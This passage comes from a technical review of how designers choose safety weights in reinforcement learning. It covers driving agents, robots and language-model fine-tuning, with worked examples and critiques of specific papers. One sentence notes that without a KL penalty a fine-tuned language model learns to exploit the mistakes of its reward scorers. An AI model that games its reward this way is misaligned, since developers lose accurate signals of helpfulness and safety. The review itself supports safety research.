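| Steps taken | 998 | 1100 (the maximum) | 651 |
| Share of right-lane bonus earned | 44% | 83% | 0% |
| Share of lane-centre bonus earned | 70% | 91.5% | 65% |

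The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the PPO agents: 5.8 km/h on the first road, and 30 km/h and 712 steps on the harder one.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues conclude that they have effectively built a safe environment, since all the policies had about as many crash-free episodes as the LPPO policy. But the best policy in that environment was also meant to do the task as well as safety allows, and on the first road the PPO agents fell far short of that.

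The published averages suggest that learning failed there and that the reward was sound. The LPPO car earned lane bonuses of about 0.31 per step, or roughly 307 per episode. Crash penalties took away about 26 on average, leaving about 280. The slow car earned more in lane bonuses, about 0.53 per step, but lost about 0.44 of that for driving too slowly, so it finished with about 100. The LPPO car therefore had higher safety and task returns. Ignoring discounting, this means its policy scores higher than the slow one at every positive weight, which fits the researchers' suspicion that learning had settled on a poor local solution.

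The agents failed in a similar way on the harder road. At a weight of 5.7, the right-lane bonus is worth up to 2.85 per step, and speed is worth at most 0.2. Over 651 steps, even half the right-lane bonus would add more than 900 to the return, three times the largest possible arrival bonus, but the agents earned none of it. One reason may be the size of the crash penalty, which is 11,400 after weighting. That equals the full right-lane bonus for 4000 steps, and a network that has to predict numbers that large may miss small differences.

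The experiments also included no other weight. At a weight of 1, an agent that crashed would still receive a penalty of 2000 and lose the arrival bonus, so agents trained at 1 might have crashed just as rarely. The low crash rates are evidence that 5.7 was enough for PPO on these roads, but they may be mostly due to the penalty of 2000.

### Do the final coefficients have to be sufficient?

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues argue that LPPO learns safe policies, which suggests that its coefficients have encouraged safe behaviour. A stronger argument comes from how PPO learns. It follows a gradient, the direction of change in the policy that raises the objective fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so apart from PPO's limits on step size, a step with coefficients $c_S$ and $c_T$ moves the policy in the same direction as a step on the single reward with weight $c_S/c_T$. If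 the policy and the coefficients both settle, no small change to the policy would raise the scalarised return at that weight.

A much larger change still might. Suppose the car behind the cyclist learns to stay far behind while its safety coefficient is high, and then stops trying to overtake. Its safety return is now steady, so the multiplier falls to zero and the ratio returns to $\beta_S/\beta_T$, say 3. This car remains perfectly safe, but the threshold is 8, so a new car trained at a weight of 3 would wait for a gap and then overtake. The first car is safe because of the order in which it learned, which a fixed weight cannot reproduce.

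Torquet Luna's bachelor's thesis, *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning* (2024), co-supervised by Rodriguez-Soto, contains a real example of such a ratio. She adapted LPPO to a small gathering game with two agents. She chose learning rates of 1 for ethics and 0.5 for the task, and set the multiplier to zero whenever the ethical loss was stable. Once learning had settled, the ratio of the coefficients was therefore 2, regardless of the environment. Her agents learned policies similar to those of agents trained at a fixed ethical weight of 10, but a designer who took the weight from the end of the run would have got 2, which depends only on the two learning rates.

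In the driving program, by contrast, the coefficient rose to 5.7 and stayed there, but it's unclear what that number measures. The multiplier rose when the current safety loss was worse than the average of recent losses. If the car crashed at a constant rate, the loss would stay steady and the multiplier wouldn't rise. The loss is also a poor measure of how safe a policy is, because PPO calculates it from advantages. These compare each action with the policy's own average, so they average about zero whether or not the policy is safe.

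The coefficient and the weight may also be in different units, because many PPO programs divide advantages by their standard deviation before using them. If a program did this separately for each objective, with standard deviations of 50 for safety and 2 for the task, a coefficient of 5.7 would correspond to a weight of only 0.23 on the original rewards. The driving paper doesn't say whether its program rescaled the advantages.

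The convergence proof doesn't help either, because it requires the task's learning rate to shrink faster than the safety rate, which makes the ratio $\beta_S/\beta_T$ grow without limit. With rates of $1/t^{0.6}$ for safety and $1/t^{0.9}$ for the task, the ratio is about 8 after a thousand updates and 63 after a million. A designer could get almost any weight by choosing when to stop. Fixing the task coefficient at 1, as in the driving experiments, avoids this but breaks the conditions of the proof.

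The final coefficients are therefore a reasonable first guess at a sufficient weight, but the designer has to test them by training a new agent.

### Is the weight minimal?

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that their weight is not necessarily close to the minimum. The multiplier falls only when the learner is safer than the tolerance requires. For the car, the best safety return is 0. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a multiplier above 8, a perfect learner stays far behind and has 0.1 to spare, so the multiplier falls by $0.1\eta$ at each update until it reaches 8. A smaller tolerance makes each decrease smaller, and with a tolerance of zero a multiplier of 80 would stay at 80, because the car cannot be safer than required.

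The weight also includes the safety learning rate $\beta_S$, which the designer chose before training. With the task coefficient at 1, the formula gives $c_S = \beta_S + \lambda$, so the weight can never be smaller than $\beta_S$. The three driving runs agree closely, which shows that the result is repeatable at one group of settings. Repeating the runs with a different $\beta_S$ or $\eta$ would better test whether 5.7 reflects the environment.

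The researchers suggest using their weight as the upper end of a binary search. This saves only one trial, since searching from 0 to 5.7 takes five trials to narrow the range to a width of 0.2, and searching from 0 to 10 takes six. Training an agent at 5.7 to check the upper end would use up that saving. The approach would help more in an environment where the designer has no idea how large the weight should be. The researchers also hope to modify LPPO to keep the multiplier small.

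### Who needs a weight?

The LPPO run had already trained a car to reach its goal without crashing in 98.7% of episodes. A designer who only wants to use that car doesn't need the second and third steps of Safety Embedding, which led to a worse driver on the same road in the experiment.

The group's answer is that other agents will learn in the environment. *Guaranteeing the learning of ethical behaviour through MORL* (2021) describes the aim as designing the environment so that an agent can learn to behave ethically with a basic learning method. A single reward prevents the people training such agents from ranking the task first or ignoring safety altogether, as they could if the designer published the two rewards separately.

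This is a good reason when the designer controls the rewards but not the learning, as with real payments or a simulator that runs on the designer's own servers. It is weaker when outsiders run the simulator on their own machines, because they can edit the reward. The PPO agents also tested this use directly, since they learned from the single reward with a standard algorithm. None of the three learned the task on the road for which the researchers had computed the weight.

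### Learning without a fixed weight

Designers who train their own agents can apply the ranking directly. Skalse and colleagues also describe a lexicographic version of Q-learning. In each state, the agent keeps only the actions whose estimated safety value is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best, and chooses among them by task value. The algorithm provably finds the safety-first policy if $\tau$ is smaller than every gap between the values of two actions. Designers usually don't know those gaps in advance, but the loss of safety is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 for $\tau = 0.01$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99.

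*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* presents a related method that first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome and then maximises return among the safest policies. The method learns masks that rule out unsafe actions. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank safety above reward for agents that learn only from recorded data, in settings where violations during training are unacceptable.

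Comparing every action is impossible when steering can take any value in a range. LPPG-RL, the method by Qiu and colleagues, works with gradients instead. It calculates one gradient for each objective and looks for the direction closest to the task gradient that doesn't reduce safety. With one safety objective, let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the two gradients. If their dot product $g_S \cdot g_T$ is zero or positive, a small step along $g_T$ does no harm, and the agent takes it. If it is negative, the agent removes the harmful part:

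$$d = g_T - \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S \rVert^2}\, g_S$$

For example, a policy with two adjustable numbers might have $g_S = (0, 2)$ and $g_T = (3, -1)$. Their dot product is −2, so $d = (3, -1) + 0.5 \times (0, 2) = (3, 0)$. The agent changes only the first number, which has no immediate effect on safety.

The 0.5 in this calculation is in effect a safety weight. LPPG-RL calculates a new one at every update where the objectives conflict, just large enough to cancel the conflict, and uses none otherwise. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight, but the run doesn't produce a single weight to publish.

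The calculation uses a linear approximation of safety, which is accurate only for very small steps. Qiu and colleagues derive a maximum step size that keeps every objective from getting worse, and it is proportional to $g_S \cdot d$. That product is zero whenever the agent has removed a conflict, so the maximum step size is also zero. In practice the agent takes a step anyway and may lose a little safety each time.

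A projected step also doesn't improve safety, so an unsafe agent could stay unsafe. To address this, the method sometimes ignores the lower objectives, which the researchers call subproblem exploration. At each update it draws a number $N$ at random and considers only the top $N$ objectives, treating the $N$th as the task. With one safety objective and one task, about half the updates optimize only safety.

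With many ranked objectives, finding the best direction requires an iterative calculation. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto one condition after another and corrects for earlier projections. With a single goal, the algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 milliseconds for three general-purpose solvers. With 100 goals, it took about three seconds and had no clear advantage over those solvers.

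They tested the whole method on a simple map, where an agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. They compared it with LPPO and with the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The figures are average returns over ten seeds after a million steps. An obstacle return of 0 means the agent avoided the obstacle.

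| Method | One goal: obstacle | One goal: goal | Two goals: obstacle | Two goals: first goal | Two goals: second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | −19 | 714 | 0 | 631 | 246 (missed) |
| LPPO | −20 | 740 | −10 | 753 | 382 (missed) |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | −12 | 704 | 0 | 199 (missed) | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 0 | 427 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full method completed every objective in both tasks, and it did so again when the researchers swapped the priorities of the two goals. Its goal return was lower in the first task because it went around the obstacle. Without subproblem exploration, the agent reached only the less important of the two goals, because it gathered most of its experience near that goal.

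The map is much simpler than a road. Qiu and colleagues attribute LPPO's failures to its sensitivity to the multiplier settings, so LPPO might do better with more tuning, but that tuning requires extra training runs. Torquet Luna describes an exhaustive search for the learning rates and the multiplier's step size, and reports that the code released with the original LPPO paper didn't reproduce the published results. Safety Embedding depends on a successful LPPO run, so its total training includes any runs used to find settings at which LPPO learns to be safe.

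## Searching over weights without retraining

A search only requires knowing how safe the best policy would be at each weight it tries. Training an agent to find this out takes a lot of computation, so several research groups have kept the search but replaced the training run with an estimate that takes much less. For robots and games, the estimate comes from a single network that learns to act at every weight, and for language models, it comes from a formula and a collection of sampled answers.

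### One policy for every weight

An ordinary policy chooses an action based on the state. A weight-conditioned policy also takes the safety weight as input, so a designer can make the same car more or less cautious after training by changing that weight. *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2023) combines such a policy with binary search.

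At the start of each training episode, their program draws a weight at random, and the agent acts as its policy for that weight dictates. The program stores every step, with the task reward and the safety cost kept apart. The networks then learn from stored steps paired with newly drawn weights, so a step taken at a weight of 1 can also improve the policy for a weight of 5. With $c$ for the cost of a step, the agent maximises

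$$\frac{R_{\text{task}} - w\,c}{1 + w}$$

Dividing by $1 + w$ stops the rewards from growing with the weight.

The search relies on a separate network that estimates the future cost of each action at each weight. At each trial weight, the program averages the estimated cost over many states and compares the average with the limit. Each trial requires network evaluations instead of millions of training steps.

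The states for this average can come from the stored training data or from the robot's current situation. With current states, the weight changes with the surroundings, and the program smooths it with a moving average.

If the network underestimates costs, the search will accept a weight that is too small. Lee and colleagues therefore add a training term that raises the estimated cost of actions missing from the stored data. They also prove that the policy converges to the optimal policy for every weight at once, but the proof assumes finitely many actions and exact calculations, so it doesn't cover their neural networks.

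### Tests on simulated and real robots

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, in which one of two simulated robots moved to a series of goals or pressed a series of buttons while avoiding hazards. Binary search on the estimated costs chose a weight that kept the average cost within the limit on all four tasks, but left up to 37% of the allowed cost unused.

On three tasks, the single network traded off reward and cost as safely as the other methods, which each trained a policy for one cost limit. On the fourth, in which the simpler robot pressed buttons, the network was less safe and less efficient than the other methods. Low costs are hard to achieve on that task, and the network did not learn the full range of behaviour.

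The researchers also compared their policy at a weight of 0.6 with an agent trained only at that weight for the same number of steps. The weight-conditioned policy had the higher scalarised return, 4.6 against 2.6. These scores must use a different scale from the published averages, because the dedicated agent's reward of 9.0 and cost of 17.2 give −0.8, not 2.6, in the formula above. The two learners still behaved differently at the same weight, so a designer who wants to publish a weight for others to use should train an ordinary agent at that weight first.

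Next, they took a policy trained among eight hazards and tested it among four and among twelve. With twelve hazards, using current states instead of stored ones cut the cost by 9% but also cut the reward by 17%. With four, it raised the reward by 6% but also raised the cost by 39%. They emphasise the two improvements, but the method did not improve reward and cost at the same time. It did move along the trade-off in a sensible direction, becoming more careful among more hazards.

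The last test used a Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. It learned in simulation, then drove among real obstacles and pedestrians without further training. SAC-PID adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, while CPO and OffTRC restrict each policy update.

| Method | Reward, crowded simulation | Cost, crowded simulation | Reward, real world | Cost, real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
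| SAC-PID | 22.3 | 83.8 | 26.1 | 27.6 |
| CPO | 20.8 | 81.4 | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| OffTRC | 19.8 | 69.8 | 27.4 | 17.6 |
| Weight-conditioned policy | 17.9 | 68.4 | 25.0 | 3.7 |

In the real world, OffTRC's cost was about a fifth of the best rival's, and its reward was slightly lower. The two methods had almost the same cost in the crowded simulation, while in a sparse simulation OffTRC's was lower, at 12.0 against 16.1. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so the large real-world difference may be partly luck.

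The agent often ran unsafe policies even late in training, because the program kept drawing small safety weights until the end. This rules the method out for robots that have to learn in the real world, unless somebody finds a safer way to choose the weights.

### Envelope Q-learning

Using the objective weights as a network input is an older idea. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which makes such a network learn faster by using what it learns under one set of weights to improve its predictions for others. For every action, the network predicts a separate return for each objective.

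Suppose the car behind the cyclist is learning what to do at a weight of 3, and at that weight the network so far predicts the returns of slow overtaking, 8 for the task and −2 for safety. At a weight of 5, it has already learned that waiting for a gap gives 5 and −0.5. An ordinary update at a weight of 3 uses only the first pair, which scores $8 - 3 \times 2 = 2$. The envelope update also scores the predictions for other weights at a weight of 3. Waiting scores $5 - 3 \times 0.5 = 3.5$, so the network learns from that pair instead, and the car doesn't have to rediscover waiting at every weight.

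Yang and colleagues proved that repeating this update leads to the best scalarised return at every weight. In practice, each update compares only a small random sample of weights.

They tested the algorithm in four environments, with five runs each. In the submarine treasure game it was only slightly better than ordinary updates, because both found nearly all the optimal policies. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, its average score at random weights was 321, against 163 for ordinary updates, though both scores varied a lot between runs.

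In a game about picking fruit from a branching tree, the network found nearly all of 32 optimal policies in 5,000 episodes, but its coverage was noticeably worse when there were 128. Covering more policies evidently requires a longer training run. Someone looking for one safety threshold doesn't need every policy, and could draw training weights only from a range around the likely threshold.

Yang and colleagues also searched over weights without retraining, though for a different purpose. They gave the trained agent a new task with a single score, hid which objective the score rewarded, and adjusted only the weights to maximize the score. In the fruit game, 15 episodes were enough to put most of the weight on the right nutrient. In Super Mario Bros., the largest weight fell on the right objective in only three of five tests after 100 episodes. Running a trained policy takes little compute,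 but a search based on a few noisy episodes can still choose the wrong weights.

### A stored set of policies

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* against using one network for all weights. Improving the policy for one weight can worsen the policy for another, and the range of possible weights grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Their method, C-MORL, stores a set of separate policies.

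One method begins by training a few policies at fixed weights. It then looks for gaps between their returns and trains the policies beside the largest gaps a little further. Each extra step improves one objective while keeping the return on every other objective to at least a set share of its previous value, usually 90%. For any new weight, the program picks the stored policy with the highest scalarised return.

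Safety rewards are often negative, and this rule doesn't work for negative returns. If the safety return is −2, then 90% of it is −1.8, so the return would be below the threshold before the step began. Adding a constant to make all the returns positive avoids the problem.

A designer with a safety limit can compare the measured returns of stored policies and choose the one that earns the most within the limit, without searching for a weight. The stored policies could include overtaking at medium speed, which no weight selects. If others need a weight, the designer can calculate one from the same returns with the intersection formula, but it still has to be checked by training.

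Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks with up to nine objectives. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one stored policy matches or beats on every objective. C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten tasks. On a mining task it had more than three times the hypervolume of envelope Q-learning after the same 500,000 steps, but in the fruit game the two were almost equal. None of the tests included a safety limit, so they measure how well a method covers the trade-offs but not how reliably it finds a safe policy.

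Coverage also depended on the length of training. On a hopping-robot task, doubling the total training from 1.5 million to 3 million steps raised the hypervolume by about 4%. With the total kept at 1.5 million steps, starting with eleven policies instead of six lowered the hypervolume by about 5%, because each policy had less training.

### The optimal policy of a language model

A language model is also a policy, with the user's prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, or train it further, to give answers that score well for helpfulness. The scores come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Another scorer can rate safety, and the developer then has to choose a safety weight.

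Fine-tuning normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the reference model, because without it the model will learn to exploit the scorers' mistakes. Unlike the reference policy in the gathering game, the reference model is only a starting point and may be unsafe. The penalty also makes it possible to write a formula for the optimal policy without training.

For one prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability after fine-tuning. Let $r(y)$ and $s(y)$ be the answer's scores for helpfulness and safety. Fine-tuning tries to maximise

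$$\sum_y q(y)\,\bigl[r(y) + w\,s(y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Now define a candidate policy, with $Z$ as the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) + w\,s(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

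Solving this for the scores gives $r(y) + w\,s(y) = \beta\ln\bigl(q^*(y)/p(y)\bigr) + \beta\ln Z$. If we substitute that into the objective, $p(y)$ cancels and leaves

$$\beta\ln Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The sum is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when $q = q^*$. The candidate is therefore the only optimal policy.

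Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers. A has a helpfulness of 2 and a safety of 0, B has 1 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy gives B with probability

$$\frac{e^{1+w}}{e^{2} + e^{1+w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1-w}}$$

With no safety weight, B's share falls from 50% to 27%, because training favours the more helpful answer. For B to appear at least 70% of the time, the developer needs $e^{w-1} \ge 7/3$, so $w$ must be at least $1 + \ln(7/3) \approx 1.85$. A binary search from 0 to 4 would find the same weight by evaluating the formula at 2 (73%, passes), 1 (50%, fails), 1.5 (62%, fails) and so on.

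B's share rises gradually with the weight, whereas the car's behaviour changed in jumps. The KL penalty smooths the change, as the entropy bonus used by Ying and colleagues does, so the developer can meet a limit exactly. But no finite weight removes A entirely, and getting B 99.9% of the time takes a weight of about 7.9. The method is therefore better suited to meeting a safety limit than to maximising safety.

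A real model has far too many possible answers to list. The developer instead samples answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the reference model, scores them, and estimates the safety of the optimal policy at any weight as a weighted average:

$$\hat S(w) = \frac{\sum_i s(y_i)\,e^{(r(y_i) + w\,s(y_i))/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{(r(y_i) + w\,s(y_i))/\beta}}$$

The developer averages this over many prompts and reuses the same scored answers for every trial weight, so the search needs no new answers or training.

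The shortcut depends on the model finishing its work in one action. A driver's results also depend on traffic, which the driver can't control, so reweighting whole journeys this way would favour lucky ones.

### One-Shot Safety Alignment

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this formula into a way of fine-tuning under a safety limit. The limit requires the average safety score to exceed the reference model's average, $S_{\text{ref}}$, by a margin $b$. They calculate the weight from the dual function, which gives the height of the best scalarised return, measured relative to the limit, at each weight:

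$$D(w) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + w\,\bigl(s(x,y) - S_{\text{ref}} - b\bigr)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and the inner average is over the reference model's answers. $D$ is a smooth version of the valley-shaped function that Khairy and colleagues searched, and its minimum is at the smallest sufficient weight. In the example with two answers, $D(w) = \ln\bigl(\tfrac12 e^{2 - 0.7w} + \tfrac12 e^{1 + 0.3w}\bigr)$, and the minimum is again at 1.85.

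Huang and colleagues find the smallest safety weight by gradient descent. When there are several safety requirements, each has its own weight, and gradient descent can adjust all the weights together because the function it minimizes is smooth. Their experiments used only one requirement.

MoCAN, one of the paper's two algorithms, uses existing scorers for helpfulness and safety. It calculates the safety weight, then labels the better answer in each pair according to their combined scores. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on these pairs to prefer the better answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a reinforcement learning loop.

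PeCAN is for developers who have human judgements but no scorers. It first fine-tunes one model for helpfulness alone and another for safety alone. It then scores an answer's safety by how much the safety model raises or lowers the answer's probability, and uses the other model to score helpfulness in the same way. With one safety requirement, PeCAN needs three fine-tuning runs, unless suitable models already exist.

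In the main experiment, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated weights for eight safety margins, and used MoCAN to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter version of Alpaca at each weight. The table compares the predicted and measured changes in the average safety score.

| Safety weight | Predicted change | Measured change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
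| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six predictions lie within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. This is strong evidence that the calculation works for such a model. But at the three largest weights, the middle of the interval is below the prediction, so a developer with a strict requirement should aim slightly above it. The same safety scorer produced both columns, so the table doesn't show whether its scores are accurate.

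In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN gave the safest answers at any given level of helpfulness among the methods tested, which included a model trained with a Lagrange multiplier. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, partly because its substitute scores predicted people's preferences less reliably.

Fine-tuning took about 15 hours per model on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues compare this with 20 hours on a faster processor for a method that adjusts the weight during training, and estimate that their approach saves at least 25% of the time. That figure is rough because they did not run both methods on the same machine and data. The calculation saves much more time compared with binary search, which would take 90 hours for six fine-tuning runs. The calculation needs one run, plus time to sample and score the answers. If the safety limit changes, the developer can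 reuse the scored answers.

### Successors and critics

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the same formula for the optimal policy and also reduces the problem to finding one multiplier, which it estimates from recorded preference data.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, remove the fine-tuning run as well. They calculate the weight by binary search on scored answers from the unchanged reference model. For each prompt, that model then writes several answers, and the program returns the one with the highest combined score, a method called best-of-N sampling. An earlier method, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), also steers an unchanged model, but it treats the iterative calculation by Huang and colleagues as needing too much computation to run while the model is answering. Chittepu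 and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the weight once, in advance.

In tests on two models with about three billion parameters, weights below the calculated one broke the safety limit, and larger weights met it but made the answers less helpful. A model with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. According to separate scoring models, best-of-N sampling had the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. A model fine-tuned with an adjusted multiplier did better.

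GPT-4o mini, used as a second judge, gave almost the same ratings to answers chosen with no safety weight, the calculated weight and a larger one. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that its helpfulness and safety ratings both reflect a general impression of quality, because they had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the scoring models may also be measuring differences that matter little to people.

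Chittepu and colleagues say their weight corresponds directly to the optimal policy under best-of-N sampling, but the match is only approximate. In the two-answer example, choosing the better of two samples gives B 75% of the time at every weight above 1 and 25% at every weight below 1, so the share never equals the 70% in the calculation. Developers should therefore measure safety with the number of samples they plan to use. The model must also generate all those samples for every question.

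*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shares Lu and colleagues' objection that the guarantees of Lagrangian methods cover only an average of policies, and adds that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. The objection is weaker for a calculated weight, because the KL penalty leaves a single optimal policy that meets the limit without averaging.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only to the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. In theory, the exact weight then doesn't matter as long as it is large enough. In the two-answer example, penalizing any shortfall below 70% gives exactly 70% at every weight above 1.85.

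### Errors in the calculated weight

The predicted safety at each weight is accurate only if the safety scorer is. Suppose the reference model has a third answer, C, which is as common as B and has a helpfulness of 2. C is unsafe, but the scorer gives it a safety of 1. At every weight, the optimal policy gives C about 2.7 times as often as B. Increasing the weight cannot correct this kind of mistake, since the predicted safety approaches 100% while the true share of safe answers never exceeds 27%.

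Huang and colleagues prove that the true safety gain falls short of the requirement by at most the scorer's typical error on the reference model's answers, multiplied by a factor that grows as the new model moves away from the reference. In the original example, raising B from 50% to 70% gives a factor of about 1.5. If B started at 0.1%, raising it to 70% would give a factor of about 16. With a scorer error of 0.05, the safety gain could then fall short by up to 0.8, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

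Sampling can also miss rare safe answers. If 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are safe, 128 samples will contain none of them 28% of the time. The calculation then predicts no safe answers to that prompt at any weight, so the weight must be larger to compensate on other prompts. This probably explains why Huang and colleagues got weights that were too large when they sampled fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict limits. About 600 prompts were enough, so beyond that, sampling more answers per prompt is more useful than adding prompts.

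Missing a rare unsafe answer is more dangerous, because it makes the weight too small. Huang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, at which one extra point of combined score multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by about 22,000. Suppose an unsafe answer has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing and scores one point above the rest. A sample of 128 answers would miss it almost 99% of the time, but its probability would rise to 69%.

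Chittepu and colleagues prove that their estimated weight approaches the right one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but their bound is too loose for estimating how many are needed. If scores lie between −1 and 1, weights go up to 2 and $\beta$ is 1, bringing just one of the bound's terms down to 0.1 would take about 670 billion answers per prompt.

They also warn that the weight may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those used to calculate it. As a precaution, they suggest recalculating the weight on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher results. This accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, but not for kinds of prompt that the developer never collected. The limit also applies only to the average over prompts, so a few answers may still be severely harmful.

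Finally, fine-tuning may not reach the calculated optimum. The formula allows any set of probabilities, but a real network can produce only some of them and learns from a limited number of examples. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, proves that the error from using a multiplier depends mainly on how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy, and that this error disappears if the network can match every policy.

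Some researchers respond by again changing the weight during training, when they can measure the real model's behavior. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a 2025 method that alternates between fine-tuning and updating the weight, and seeks an update that makes the final model itself converge. A simpler remedy is to test the fine-tuned model and, if it isn't safe enough, fine-tune again at a slightly larger weight. This again requires a search over training runs, but the search starts close to the right weight.
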